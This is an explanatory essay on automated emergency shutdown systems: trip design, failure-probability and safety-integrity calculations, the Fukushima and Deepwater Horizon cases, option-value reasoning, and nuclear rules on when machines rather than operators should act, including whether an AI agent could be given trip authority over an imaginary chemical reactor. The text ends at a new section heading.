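# Delegating Irreversible Emergency Actions to Automated Controllers

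## How an emergency shutdown system works

An emergency shutdown system automatically stops all or part of an industrial process when a measurement such as temperature, pressure or level passes a limit that engineers chose in advance. Chemical plants, refineries, pipelines and power stations rely on these systems. The emergency action, usually a shutdown, is called a trip, and the limit that starts it is called the set point. The sensors, logic, and valves or switches that carry out the trip form a safety instrumented system, which designers keep separate from the equipment that runs the plant day to day. The system has trip authority, which is the right to start an emergency action without anyone else's approval.

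The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61511, the main standard for these systems in the process industries. The second edition, IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), covers how companies should specify, design, install, operate and maintain a system so that they can trust it to bring a process to a safe state. The safe state is the condition a trip should reach, such as a closed feed valve and falling pressure. The first edition, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2003), ties each safety function to "a specific hazardous event". A plant can therefore be in a safe state with respect to an explosion and still be dangerous in some other way.

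### The layers of protection

The best protection is a process that cannot go badly wrong. Where chemistry or cost rules that out, companies add layers of protection, each of which should work when the one before it has failed. *Safety Life Cycle per IEC / ISA 61511* (Goteti, 2020), a training course by an engineer at the controls manufacturer Honeywell, gives the example of a pressure vessel that can safely hold 5 bar.

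The first layer is ordinary control, in which a controller opens and closes a valve to hold the vessel at 3 bar. If the valve sticks open and the pressure reaches 3.5 bar, an alarm sounds and an operator should step in. At 3.75 bar the safety instrumented system trips and shuts off the flow into the vessel. At 4 bar the pressure itself pushes open a mechanical relief valve. If something still escapes, measures such as containment walls, firefighting and evacuation limit the damage.

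The alarm exists partly for commercial reasons. Foord explains in *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing to achieve the expected risk reduction* that designers typically assume a "pre-trip" alarm will let the operator fix the problem and keep production going, with the trip as a backup if the operator fails. How often operators fail is uncertain. HSE, Britain's Health and Safety Executive, assumes that an operator in a well-designed system will miss the correct action one time in ten, and accepts one in a hundred only where the company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. Goteti puts the failure rate for people under stress at between 50 and 100 percent. In a survey of 225 companies reproduced in *Functional Safety* by Vaudrey and de Salis (2017), 43 percent assumed that an operator's response to an alarm cuts the risk tenfold, while about a quarter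 assumed that it cuts the risk by half at most.

In Goteti's calculation for the vessel, the controller fails once in ten years and the relief valve fails to open one time in a hundred, so without a trip the vessel would burst about once in 1,000 years. Adding a trip that also fails one time in a hundred reduces the frequency to once in 100,000 years, the company's target for an accident that kills one person. The calculation prudently leaves out the alarm because the alarm runs on the same controller whose failure starts the accident.

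This result depends on the failure rate assumed for the relief valve and on the assumption that the layers fail independently. Foord cites evidence that 4 percent of relief valves fail to operate as required, and at that rate the vessel bursts about once in 25,000 years. Multiplying the chances of failure is valid only if the layers fail for unrelated reasons. A common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several supposedly independent channels or layers at once, makes the true risk higher than the product.

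### One trip, from sensor to valve

The trip on Goteti's vessel has three parts. A pressure transmitter turns the pressure into an electrical signal. A logic solver, which may be a set of relays or a dedicated computer, compares that signal with the set point of 3.75 bar. When the pressure passes the set point, the logic solver cuts the current that keeps the shut-off valve open, and the valve closes.

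Once an emergency shutdown system has put the process in a safe state, IEC 61511 normally requires it to hold the process there until someone resets the system. HSE wants a justification for any trip that resets itself. The standard also calls for a manual means of tripping, such as an emergency stop button, that works independently of the logic solver, so an operator who sees something the sensors do not measure can still shut the plant down.

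Goteti's specification also covers a broken transmitter. If the signal goes bad, a repair timer starts, and the logic solver closes the valve unless technicians restore the signal before the timer runs out.

An emergency shutdown takes time, and the process may not allow much. *Process Safety Time*, from EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, gives the standard definition of the term: the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. Because this period starts at the failure, part of it has already passed when the measurement reaches the set point. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, treats the remainder separately as the response time available to the trip. The sensor, the logic and the valve must all finish within that time.

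Designers sometimes fail to check that a shutdown system can act in time. Foord describes a power station where a low temperature could make a pipe brittle within seconds. After a safety review called for action, the station connected a low-temperature trip to an electrically driven valve that took many minutes to close. Even if the trip had worked as intended, the pipe could have broken before the valve closed.

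### How often a trip fails

A demand is an occasion when the protective action is needed. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the protection fails on such an occasion. A spurious trip is the opposite error, a trip when there is no demand.

Most trips sit idle for months or years, so a fault can stay hidden. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that the chance of an undetected dangerous failure grows until someone finds the fault and repairs it. Technicians look for such faults with periodic proof tests. Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users*, give the usual approximation for a single device:

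average PFD = λ × T / 2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous failures that go undetected until a test, and T is the time between tests. The division by two comes from assuming that a fault appears, on average, halfway between tests.

Goteti applies the formula to the vessel with yearly tests. The valve suffers a hidden dangerous failure once in 10 years, the transmitter once in 100 and the logic solver once in 1,000. Their average PFDs are 0.05, 0.005 and 0.0005, which add up to 0.0555. The trip would fail on about one demand in 18, while the vessel needs a trip that fails on no more than one in 100. The valve accounts for nine-tenths of the total. HSE also describes moving parts, such as valves and their actuators, as often the least reliable in a trip. Monthly tests would bring the total below 0.005. With yearly tests, a second valve would bring it to about 0.008, provided that either valve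 alone could stop the flow and that the two do not stick for the same reason.

Engineers sort these numbers into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Green and Bell list the bands for trips that face demands only occasionally:

| Safety integrity level | Average PFD | Factor by which the trip cuts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
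| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A level applies to the whole chain from sensor to valve and depends on how the company maintains it. In one of Green and Bell's examples, testing every two years instead of every year doubles the PFD from 0.007 to 0.014 and drops the trip from SIL 2 to SIL 1, even though the equipment is the same. Many trips have no level. Vaudrey and de Salis point out that a trip needs one only when it must cut the risk more than tenfold, and that most safety trips don't have to.

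The calculation covers only random hardware failures. Goteti notes that no mathematical model exists for systematic failures, which come from human mistakes such as a wrong specification or a software bug. A trip with a very low PFD will still fail every time if its set point is wrong.

Operators can also place far more demands on a shutdown system than its designers allowed for. Vaudrey and de Salis report that operators filling a tank sometimes wait for the high-level trip to stop the pump, using the last barrier as part of the routine.

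### Voting and loss of power

Designers often install several sensors or valves instead of one. A voting rule sets how many of these channels must agree before a trip. Under 1oo2 (one out of two) either channel can start the trip, under 2oo2 both must agree, and under 2oo3 any two of three are enough. Compared with a single channel, 1oo2 misses fewer demands but causes more spurious trips, and 2oo2 does the reverse. 2oo3 is a compromise between them.

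Voting gives no protection if all the channels share a power supply and it fails. Many trips are therefore "de-energise to trip", meaning that power holds the valve open and a spring closes it if power is lost for any reason. Foord gives the 2009 disaster at the Sayano–Shushenskaya hydroelectric station in Russia as an example of the opposite arrangement. The floodgates above the ten turbines needed power to close. When the power failed, every gate stayed open, and 75 people died.

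The spring's drawback is that any power cut shuts down even a healthy plant. It also suits only some actions. HSE distinguishes passive measures, such as isolating equipment or removing power, from active ones, such as injecting a chemical that stops a reaction or supplying emergency cooling. Active measures need pumps, pressurised gas or electricity, which may have failed by the time they are needed, so HSE counts those supplies as part of the protective system.

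### A reactor with three emergency actions

An imaginary batch reactor holds ingredients that give off heat as they react. The alarm sounds at 120 °C and the trip point is 135 °C. At 160 °C the reaction runs away beyond recovery, because it makes heat faster than anything on the site can remove it. During an upset the temperature climbs 5 °C a minute, so the operator has three minutes between the alarm and the trip point, and another five minutes remain before the reaction runs away. The process safety time is longer than these eight minutes because it also includes the climb to 120 °C after the original fault.

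The steady climb is a simplification. Reactions of this kind tend to be unstable, as HSE warns, so a real batch would probably heat faster towards the end and leave less than five minutes. Three minutes is already very little time for a person to respond; according to Foord, the nuclear power industry allows operators at least 30 minutes after an alarm.

Three emergency actions are available:

- **Stop the feed.** A valve closes and no more raw material enters. The plant can restart within the hour. Material already in the vessel goes on reacting, however, so this may not be enough.
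- **Inject a quench liquid.** The liquid cools and dilutes the contents, which slows the reaction. It also ruins the batch: HSE's *Quench Systems* warns that quenching may contaminate the reactants irreversibly. The method depends on good mixing, and HSE considers it questionable where a failed stirrer may have caused the upset.
- **Vent the reactor.** Toxic gas escapes over neighbouring land and may hurt people there. HSE expects a company that relies on venting to have considered the consequences of a release straight into the air and to have installed treatment where necessary. The imaginary plant has nothing that would catch the gas.

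The rule about power failure already treats these actions differently. Closing a feed valve in every power cut wastes an hour, but opening a vent each time would put the neighbours at risk when nothing was wrong with the reactor.

With a conventional trip, engineers decide in advance which action follows which reading. An AI agent is a system built on a learned model that interprets a situation, chooses actions and carries them out through tools or equipment. If the company connected one to the reactor, the agent could weigh the temperature trend, the stirrer load and the maintenance log together before choosing among the feed valve, the quench and the vent. HSE's guidance classes any learning system in direct control of a process as "novel" and calls for an adequate risk assessment.

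Wrongly stopping the feed loses an hour's production, and wrongly quenching the reaction ruins a batch. Wrongly venting could injure or kill people outside the site, but so could failing to stop a runaway reaction. Which of these three actions, if any, may the agent start on its own?

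## Which emergency actions cannot be undone

An action is irreversible when nobody can undo its main effects soon enough, or at a low enough cost, to matter to the people affected. The effects can be irreversible even when the machinery is easy to reset. An operator could close the imaginary reactor's vent a few seconds after opening it, but nobody could recover the gas that had escaped.

| Degree | What it takes to put things right | Examples |
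|---|---|---|
| Restartable | A few hours of lost production | Closing a feed valve |
| Costly to restore | New material or equipment, or weeks of work | Ruining a batch with a quench liquid; injecting boron into a nuclear reactor, which then needs a clean-up |
| Physically permanent | Nothing restores the original | Draining a failing tank of long-lived pollutant into a river |
| Harmful to people | Nothing restores a life, and money compensates only in part | Venting toxic gas over neighbours; flooding an occupied room with carbon dioxide to put out a fire |

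Harm to people has its own row because it can come from an action that looks trivial in the other three. Cutting the power to a building takes a minute to reverse, and in that minute a patient on a ventilator may die. How irreversible an action is also depends on who bears the loss. A large company can write off a ruined batch that would bankrupt a small one.

### Safe from which hazard, and for how long

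Engineers call equipment fail-safe when its likely failures leave things in a safe state. According to *Safety systems* (2024), a guide from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation for its inspectors, the label applies only to the hazard the equipment is meant to protect against. The guide's example is a car seat belt. Manufacturers design the buckle so that its most likely failures leave it fastened, which protects the passenger in a collision. If the car then catches fire, the same failure traps the passenger inside.

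ONR also warns that safety systems can create new hazards, particularly when they operate at the wrong time. It asks for evidence that a plant will stay safe after the system has acted, either indefinitely or for long enough to bring in other protection. A full description of a safe state therefore includes which hazard the state prevents and for how long. For example, closing the reactor's feed valve prevents overfilling for as long as the valve stays closed, but it may not prevent a runaway reaction.

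### The isolation condenser at Fukushima Unit 1

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan, and its three running reactors shut down automatically. A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, so it must be cooled. Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, which the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, describes in its account of the accident. Steam from the reactor passed through tubes in a tank of colder water, condensed, and ran back into the reactor by gravity. The tank held enough water for eight hours of cooling.

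The condenser's pipes carried radioactive steam out through the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, so a broken pipe could have released the steam. The designers fitted valves that closed when a circuit detected a break or lost power. The Science Council of Japan's *Reflections and Lessons from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (Second Report)* (2017) calls the closure on power loss the condenser's fail-safe function.

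At about 15:37 a tsunami flooded the electrical rooms, and Unit 1 lost both its alternating current (AC) and its battery supply (DC). The loss of power triggered the signal to close the valves. That signal is meant to protect against a pipe break, but no pipe had broken, and closing the valves deprived the reactor of cooling it needed. *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter* calls this a "fail-dangerous system" in the circumstances.

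It is uncertain how far the valves closed. The valves inside the containment had AC motors, and a loss of DC power triggered the signal to close them. They could have closed if the DC supply failed first, but would have stayed open if the AC supply failed first. The Science Council estimates that the inner valves on one of the condenser's two loops closed almost completely. TEPCO, the plant's owner, concluded that they had not closed fully but could not tell how far open they were. The IAEA reported in 2015 that investigators had still not confirmed their position.

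The operators had also stopped the condenser themselves. It was cooling the reactor faster than the permitted 55 °C an hour, so they had shut down one loop and were opening and closing an outer valve on the other. They last closed that valve at 15:34, three minutes before the power failed. A valve designed to hold its position when power fails would have stayed closed. The Science Council nevertheless argues that such valves, which Units 2 to 6 had, could have kept the condenser working for about eight more hours and delayed the meltdown. Unit 2's operators happened to restart their cooling system at 15:39, two minutes before they lost power, and it ran for about 70 hours.

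Before the tsunami, the operators of Unit 1 had reopened the outer valve three times in a quarter of an hour. Afterwards they had no power or working indicators. At 18:18 some lamps came back on and showed that the outer valves were closed. An operator opened them, and steam came out briefly and then stopped. At 18:25 the operator closed one of them again, worried that the tank was running out of water.

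TEPCO's *Status of heat removal in the isolation condenser at Unit-1* simulates what would have happened if the valve had stayed open. By about 18:00 the water in the reactor had already fallen to the top of the fuel. The condenser could return steam as water but could not add any, and by about 19:05 hydrogen from the overheated fuel would have blocked its tubes. Keeping the valve open would have delayed the damage to the reactor vessel but not prevented it. This analysis comes from the plant's owner, although the simulation roughly matched the pressures recorded before the power failed. If it is right, the closure at 15:34 was easy to reverse at first, but less than three hours later its effects were permanent, even though the valve still worked. The site director did not realise until about 23:50 that the condenser had stopped.

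### Disconnecting the Deepwater Horizon

A riser, a wide pipe full of drilling fluid, connects a floating drilling rig to its well. The weight of the fluid helps hold back oil and gas. On the seabed, a stack of heavy valves called the blowout preventer contains rams that, in an emergency disconnect, cut the drill pipe and should seal the well. The rig then releases the riser and moves away. The crew can return to the well only after recovering or replacing equipment, so a disconnect is costly to recover from even when it works perfectly.

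*More on the Deepwater Horizon BOP Failure* (2011), a post on the specialist blog Bud's Offshore Energy, explains why the order of the steps matters. A crew wants to seal the well before releasing the riser, because releasing it also loses the column of drilling fluid inside. But if the well is already flowing, the crew needs to get away quickly. Leaving before the well is sealed may save the people on board, but oil then pours into the sea.

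On 20 April 2010, the emergency disconnect failed on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig in the Gulf of Mexico. BOEMRE, then the US offshore regulator, found in its *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011) that the crew did not notice the well flowing until 9:42 p.m., when it was already blowing drilling mud onto the rig floor. BOEMRE puts the blowout at about 9:50 p.m., and two explosions followed. Eleven people died, the rig sank two days later, and almost five million barrels of oil escaped over 87 days.

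The disconnect neither sealed the well nor released the riser. According to Bud's Offshore Energy, the people who died would probably have been safe if the rig had disconnected before the first surge, but the crew may have activated the disconnect too late to save them even if it had worked.

Several people could have ordered the rig to disconnect from its well. In testimony reproduced by Awesome Stories, Jimmy Harrell, who managed the rig for its owner, Transocean, listed the driller, the toolpusher (who supervises the drilling crew), himself and, in a real emergency, at times the captain. He also said that a rig that has moved too far from its well can bend the wellhead if the crew waits too long to disconnect.

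Ships and Oil's *Deepwater Horizon Part 3* recounts that investigators examined whether this division of command affected the crew's decisions. The US Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) lists failings in shutting down the engines and disconnecting the rig, along with bypassed alarms, among the deficiencies that contributed to the disaster. gCaptain, which quotes the passage in its *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*, objects that stopping the engines would probably also have stopped the fire pump. The shutdown would therefore have reduced the risk of an explosion but left the rig less safe in a fire.

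The division of command may have caused a delay, but the late detection came first. No matter how many people had authority to disconnect, none could use it in time without knowing that the well was flowing.

### The argument from keeping options open

One argument for reserving irreversible actions to people goes like this:

1. An irreversible action removes choices that would otherwise stay open.
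2. Open choices are valuable, because people may learn something that changes which choice is best.
3. Therefore a human should decide before anyone, or any machine, takes an irreversible action.

The conclusion follows only if we also assume that waiting keeps the choices open and that the human will provide, in time, information or judgement that the machine lacks.

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and separate work by Claude Henry the same year studied decisions such as whether to develop wilderness. They showed that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should put extra value on keeping the choice open by preserving the land, even if that person is not averse to risk. Economists call this the quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, and lists uncertainty,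 irreversibility and an opportunity to learn as its conditions.

Suppose a government would gain 100 from building a dam now, or 90 from building it next year. The valley that the dam would flood is equally likely to be worth 0 or 160 if left alone, so its average value is 80. If the government will never find out which figure is right, it should build now, because 100 is more than 80.

Now suppose that a survey will settle the question within the year. If the valley turns out to be worth nothing, the government builds the dam and gains 90. If the valley is worth 160, the government leaves it alone. The average result of waiting is (90 + 160) / 2 = 125, which beats building now. In general, where B is the payoff from building later and P the payoff from preserving:

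quasi-option value = average of max(B, P) − max(average B, average P)

Here the value of the information is 125 − 90 = 35. This value can never be negative, because people can always ignore what they learn. The year's delay loses 10, so waiting is better by 25.

Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes these two quantities. The quasi-option value is what learning is worth to someone who has already chosen to preserve. Dixit and Pindyck's measure, developed for investment decisions, is the net value of preserving, which is 25 in this example. Anyone deciding whether to wait needs the net value, because the loss from delay can exceed even a large quasi-option value.

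The result supports waiting when waiting brings information, but it doesn't specify who should decide. A temperature reading taken two minutes later is as informative to an automatic controller as to a person. An operator who has only the same data as the controller may add nothing except delay, so anyone arguing that a human should decide has to show that the human knows something more, such as that a technician is working on the sensor.

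### When waiting is irreversible too

The main objection is that doing nothing in an emergency also destroys options. Unit 1's core melted because the water boiled away while a valve stayed closed, which required no drastic step from anyone.

Delay can also do irreversible harm, which an adviser who always recommends waiting overlooks. With some kinds of pollution, delay may destroy an ecosystem for good, while a government that cuts emissions too far can relax the limits later. In such cases, the economic argument for keeping options open favours acting at once.

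When both acting and waiting can do permanent harm, the decision depends on how likely each harm is. Take the imaginary reactor at its trip point, with a few minutes left before the reaction runs away. Assume that venting would kill one neighbour on average and that an uncontrolled runaway would kill 20 people. Let *p* be the chance that the reaction will run away unless someone vents the reactor. Let *q* be the chance that a short delay would make venting too late, given that the reaction will run away without it. Assume also that the delay is long enough to find out for certain whether the danger is real.

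- Venting now costs 1 death on average.
- Waiting, and then venting only if the danger is real, costs *p* × (1 + 19*q*) deaths on average.

Waiting is better as long as its cost stays below 1, which sets a limit on *q*:

| Chance that the runaway is real (*p*) | Waiting is better only if the chance of being too late (*q*) is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.6% |

A check is worth a considerable risk of being too late if the danger is probably a false alarm, but almost no such risk if the danger is probably real. In practice a check would leave some doubt, so it justifies less risk than these limits allow, and a delay that revealed nothing would justify none.

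The numbers also apply only if the plant must vent fully or not at all. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value change when a decision-maker can choose how much of an action to take. A plant that could open its vent partway, or send the gas through treatment equipment, would need a different calculation.

### The three reactor actions

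A stopped feed can be restarted, so waiting for approval protects very little, and the delay lets in more material. Stopping the feed also leaves the quench and the vent available, and it may gain time to find out what is wrong. The option-value argument therefore favours letting the AI agent stop the feed at once. The engineers would still have to check which hazards this affects, because in a process where a cold feed carries heat away, closing the valve could make the temperature rise faster.

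**Injecting the quench liquid** ruins the batch, so checking first, for example whether the stirrer still works, may save it. But the quench can also make venting unnecessary if it cools the reactor in time. A company that makes the agent wait to save a batch therefore accepts some extra chance of having to release the gas. It can decide beforehand how much extra chance to accept, since it knows what a batch costs long before any emergency.

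**Venting the reactor** endangers neighbours who never agreed to the risk. A mistaken release would be the worst error of the three, so the chance to learn more before venting is especially valuable, but failing to vent could kill more people. The company may also want a named person to answer for the decision. It would have to justify that on grounds of responsibility, because the value of waiting is not a reason for it.

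If the agent has already stopped the feed and injected the quench, and several independent sensors still show the temperature climbing, a false alarm is unlikely. If the chance of a real runaway is 90 percent, even a one-in-a-hundred chance that delay would make venting too late is enough to favour opening the vent immediately.

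## When a machine may act without a human decision

The main reason to give a machine trip authority is that delay is dangerous. The case rests on three claims: harm can arrive before people work out what is wrong, people are most likely to make mistakes just after an upset begins, and engineers can often settle the right response in advance. Where all three are true, asking an operator for approval adds delay and another chance of error, and the operator can contribute little that the designers have not already considered.

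The case also assumes that the machine's mistakes will do less harm than the delays and errors it prevents. That is easy to accept for a feed valve that can reopen within the hour, but it was much harder to accept for injecting boron into a nuclear reactor, which American regulators and electricity companies argued about for a decade.

### The 30-minute rule

Some emergencies leave no time for a human decision. A nuclear reactor normally shuts down when control rods, which absorb neutrons, drop or slide into its core. According to *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule*, a 2003 review by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the pressure in a reactor made by Westinghouse could pass a stress limit about 100 seconds after the rods failed to respond to a disturbance. In reactors made by Combustion Engineering, it could take 47 seconds.

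*Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) explains a general principle of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation to its inspectors. If a fault needs a response in less than about 30 minutes, the safety system should start automatically and work without human help. The equipment must therefore have enough capacity to work alone. A cooling system, for example, needs enough water to last through the early part of the emergency.

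ONR sets out the timing as a series of points. The minutes in this table are invented:

| Point | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The plant needs the safety system | 0 min |
| T1 | Operators receive an indication of that need | 1 min |
| Tp | Operators have diagnosed the problem and are ready to act | 13 min |
| T2 | Earliest time at which the design may count on operators starting to act | 31 min |
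| Tc | Operators finish the task | 36 min |
| T3 | Last moment at which the safety system can start and still succeed | 40 min |
| T4 | The plant reaches a safe state | 50 min |

T2 comes at least 30 minutes after T1. If the diagnosis takes longer, T2 is delayed until Tp. A design may depend on operators only if Tc comes before T3. This design passes because its Tc comes four minutes before T3.

Suppose instead that the safety system had to start by minute 25. The operators would probably be ready at minute 13 and finished by minute 18. The designers still could not count on them, so they would have to make the system start automatically.

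ONR's 30 minutes start when operators receive the indication, even if the fault began earlier. WENRA, the association of western European nuclear regulators, starts its 30 minutes at the initiating event. If 20 minutes pass before any alarm sounds, operators have ten minutes to understand the problem under WENRA's rule and the full 30 under ONR's. On the Deepwater Horizon, a period that started when the well began to flow would have included time the crew did not have to respond.

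During the 30 minutes, operators can still start a safety system before the automatic signal does, or try to restore one that has failed, but they should not be able to stop one that is working correctly.

### Why 30 minutes?

ONR acknowledges that the 30-minute figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. Such an analysis would give a different answer for each fault and plant. The figure is a design principle meant to make companies build equipment that doesn't depend on quick human action. It is based on the claim that operators are most likely to make mistakes right after an upset begins, when they may be under stress and face many alarms before they understand what is happening.

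This is a reason to have a waiting period, but it does not determine how long that period should be. NRC staff working on the American rule on failed reactor shutdowns thought nobody should rely on operators for the first ten minutes of an accident. The IAEA suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere on the site. Extra time does little to help an operator whose instruments are misleading, and ONR cautions that time is never the only influence on operators' performance and may not be the main one.

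The exceptions follow from the same reasoning. ONR accepts that a crane driver might respond in much less than 30 minutes because the driver is already controlling the load, the possible faults are few and obvious, and the right action is always to stop. A company may also show that people can respond in less than 30 minutes at some nuclear chemical plants, where the right action is to leave the building. Companies with older plants can argue case by case that automation is not reasonably practicable. The 30-minute expectation does not cover severe accidents beyond those the plant was designed to withstand, but ONR wants inspectors to treat any claim about quick operator action in such accidents with considerable caution.

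The figure comes from the 2014 edition of ONR's safety principles. ONR has since released a draft replacement for consultation, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). Under the draft, inspectors should put the overall balance of safety ahead of rigidly satisfying each principle, and companies may take a different approach if they can show an equivalent safety outcome.

### How much credit an operator gets for answering an alarm

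Companies that run process plants usually express their trust in operators as a probability. HSE assumes that an operator misses the correct action one time in ten, so a company can claim that an alarm cuts the risk tenfold. A British nuclear designer has to design a plant that can cope without operator action during the first half hour. When calculating the plant's overall risk, ONR allows the owner to count that action as additional protection, based on realistic estimates of operator performance.

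A task force of NRC staff used figures that depend on the time available. The figures appear in *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram* (Minogue, 1983), the papers that accompanied the draft American rule. A "scram" is the rapid shutdown of a reactor, and an "anticipated transient" is an upset that engineers expect during the reactor's life.

| Time available to the operator | Assumed chance of failure |
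|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 50% |
| 12 minutes | 16% |
| 17 minutes | 5% |

The operator of the imaginary chemical reactor has three minutes between the alarm and the trip point. Suppose an upset happens once in ten years and the trip fails one time in 100. If the operator misses one alarm in ten, the operator and the trip both fail about once in 10,000 years. If the operator misses half the alarms, that rises to about once in 2,000 years. A company that assumed one missed alarm in ten when the operator really missed half would underestimate the risk by a factor of five, even if its calculations for the trip were correct.

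The task force had a complicated nuclear emergency in mind, so its figures may be too pessimistic for a chemical plant. An operator who only has to press one button in response to an unambiguous alarm is in much the same position as the crane driver. A company that claims a tenfold reduction from a three-minute response should be able to show that the task is that simple.

### The dispute over boron injection

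A boiling-water reactor makes steam directly in its core and sends it to a turbine. If the control rods do not go in, operators can stop the reaction by pumping in a boron solution, which absorbs neutrons. Operators traditionally start this backup by hand. The task force assumed that an unnecessary injection would keep the plant shut for ten days and cost $5 million in replacement power.

Using it too late could be far worse. A reactor whose rods have failed goes on making steam. If the valves in the main steam pipes close, all the steam goes into a pool of water inside the containment, and the pool heats up quickly. Regulators had set a limit of 200 °F (93 °C) for the pool because they had no test data showing that it would condense steam smoothly above that temperature. Without smooth condensation, the containment might fail, and core cooling might fail with it.

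In June 1980 operators at Browns Ferry Unit 3 in Alabama tried to shut down their reactor, and 76 of its 185 control rods failed to go in fully. This was a common-cause failure: water had collected in pipework that has to be empty for the rods to move. The operators needed several more attempts, over about a quarter of an hour, to insert the rest.

The following year the NRC published three alternative rules for comment:

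- Joseph Hendrie, a former NRC chairman, proposed making boron injection automatic in boiling-water reactors.
- The NRC's staff wanted backup systems to start automatically unless a company could show that an operator would have enough information and could reasonably be expected to act correctly in time.
- A group of electricity companies proposed larger boron pumps for new plants and training for operators, who would still start the pumps. The group also argued that the rods were five to ten times less likely to fail than the NRC assumed.

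Most of the electricity companies that commented wanted no rule, although the idea of automatic injection had come from within the industry. Ohio Citizens for Responsible Energy's *OCRE Brief on the History and Intent of the ATWS Rule* (1984) recounts that General Electric, which designed the reactors, proposed it in 1974 and that electricity companies rejected it. The group wrote the brief to win a licensing case, so its account of the companies' motives is partisan, but it quotes General Electric's report directly.

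In 1980, NRC staff also considered automatic injection with a two-minute delay to reduce the number of expensive false starts. In the fastest emergencies, that delay would have used up all the time available.

### What automatic injection was worth

The task force compared manual and automatic injection by estimating how often each would let the pool pass its temperature limit. It assumed 4.3 significant upsets a year. It also assumed the plant would have a separate electrical system for inserting the rods, which left a one-in-100,000 chance that the rods would fail in any one upset.

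If operators start the boron injection by hand, they must begin the emergency procedure (which includes the injection), control the water level, and set up long-term cooling. Their chance of failing at one or more of these tasks depends on where the steam goes.

- **The steam valves close (30 percent of upsets).** Operators have about two minutes to begin. The chances of failure at the three tasks are 50, 10 and 5 percent, so the chance that something goes wrong is 1 − (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95), or 57 percent.
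- **The steam valves stay open (70 percent of upsets).** Much of the steam goes to the condenser instead of the pool, which gives operators about 17 minutes. The chance of failure at each task is 5 percent, so the chance that something goes wrong is 1 − 0.95³, or 14 percent.

The weighted average is 27 percent. With automatic injection, which fails one time in 100 and leaves operators to arrange only the long-term cooling, the average falls to 6 percent. A manual plant would therefore exceed the limit about once in 85,000 years, and an automatic one about once in 390,000 years.

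To put a price on the difference, the task force assumed that passing the limit would lead to an accident costing $10 billion, and that a plant would run for 30 years. Minogue gives the results for each plant:

| Change | Added benefit | Added cost | Benefit divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rod system and larger manual boron system | $12.3 million | $3.5 million | 3.5 |
| Automatic injection, existing plant | $2.8 million | $22.5 million | 0.13 |
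| Automatic injection, new plant or one that already has the equipment | $2.8 million | $5.0 million | 0.56 |

Equipment and engineering for an existing plant would cost $3.35 million. Closing the plant to install the equipment would cost another $10 million, and one spurious injection would cost $5 million. A new plant avoids the closure, so the possible spurious injection would be its largest cost.

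The task force recommended automatic injection for new plants even though, on these numbers, it did not pay for itself there. It judged the consequences of a failed shutdown in a boiling-water reactor serious enough to justify the expense.

The result depends heavily on how reliable the operators are, and the industry had not agreed on a figure for that. The NRC later reviewed risk studies for 33 plants and found that the assumed chance of operators failing to start injecting boron ranged from one in 10,000 to one in two. The plants had similar designs, procedures and training, so real differences between operators could hardly explain that range.

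Using both extremes in the task force's calculation, for both kinds of upset, gives a benefit from automation of between about $0.7 million and about $6.4 million. Automating a new plant is worthwhile at the high end of that range but not at the low end. Automating an existing plant costs $22.5 million, far more than the benefit even at the high end. The regulator therefore had a sound economic reason to treat old and new plants differently, even though an emergency would develop just as quickly in both.

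### The 1984 rule and its results

The NRC published its final rule in June 1984. The rule required boron injection to start automatically in boiling-water reactors that received a construction permit after 26 July 1984, and in earlier ones "designed and built to include this feature". All other boiling-water reactors needed a larger boron system, but operators could start it manually.

The wording gave companies with unfinished plants a reason to leave the feature out. According to Ohio Citizens for Responsible Energy, the company building the Perry plant in Ohio accepted General Electric's automatic design in 1981 but later switched to manual starting. The company then argued that the rule did not apply because it was building the system for manual use. The group replied that any company could escape the rule by doing the same, and that the company itself had estimated that automation at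 Perry would cost only $100,000. The group compared that sum with the price of equipment elsewhere. The task force estimated that a single spurious injection would cost 50 times as much as automating Perry.

The NRC lists automatic injection at only three units, two at Limerick in Pennsylvania and one at Nine Mile Point in New York, and does not list it at Perry. The review concludes that the rule as a whole worked and cost $166 million across 102 plants instead of the expected $354 million. Most of the saving came from spurious shutdowns, which cost $24 million instead of the predicted $212 million. These sums cover all the equipment that the rule required, hardly any of which was automatic boron injection. The industry's estimates therefore seem to have been too pessimistic about false alarms in general, but the sums don't measure how often automatic boron systems would have started by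 mistake.

The biggest improvement came from a decline in automatic shutdowns, which had little to do with the new equipment. Shutdowns fell from about four per reactor each year in 1983 to one every two years by the late 1990s, so there were far fewer occasions on which the rods could fail. This decline also weakened the case for automating the backup. With 0.5 upsets a year instead of 4.3, the task force's $2.8 million benefit shrinks to about $330,000, while a spurious injection costs as much as before.

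### Faults nobody foresaw

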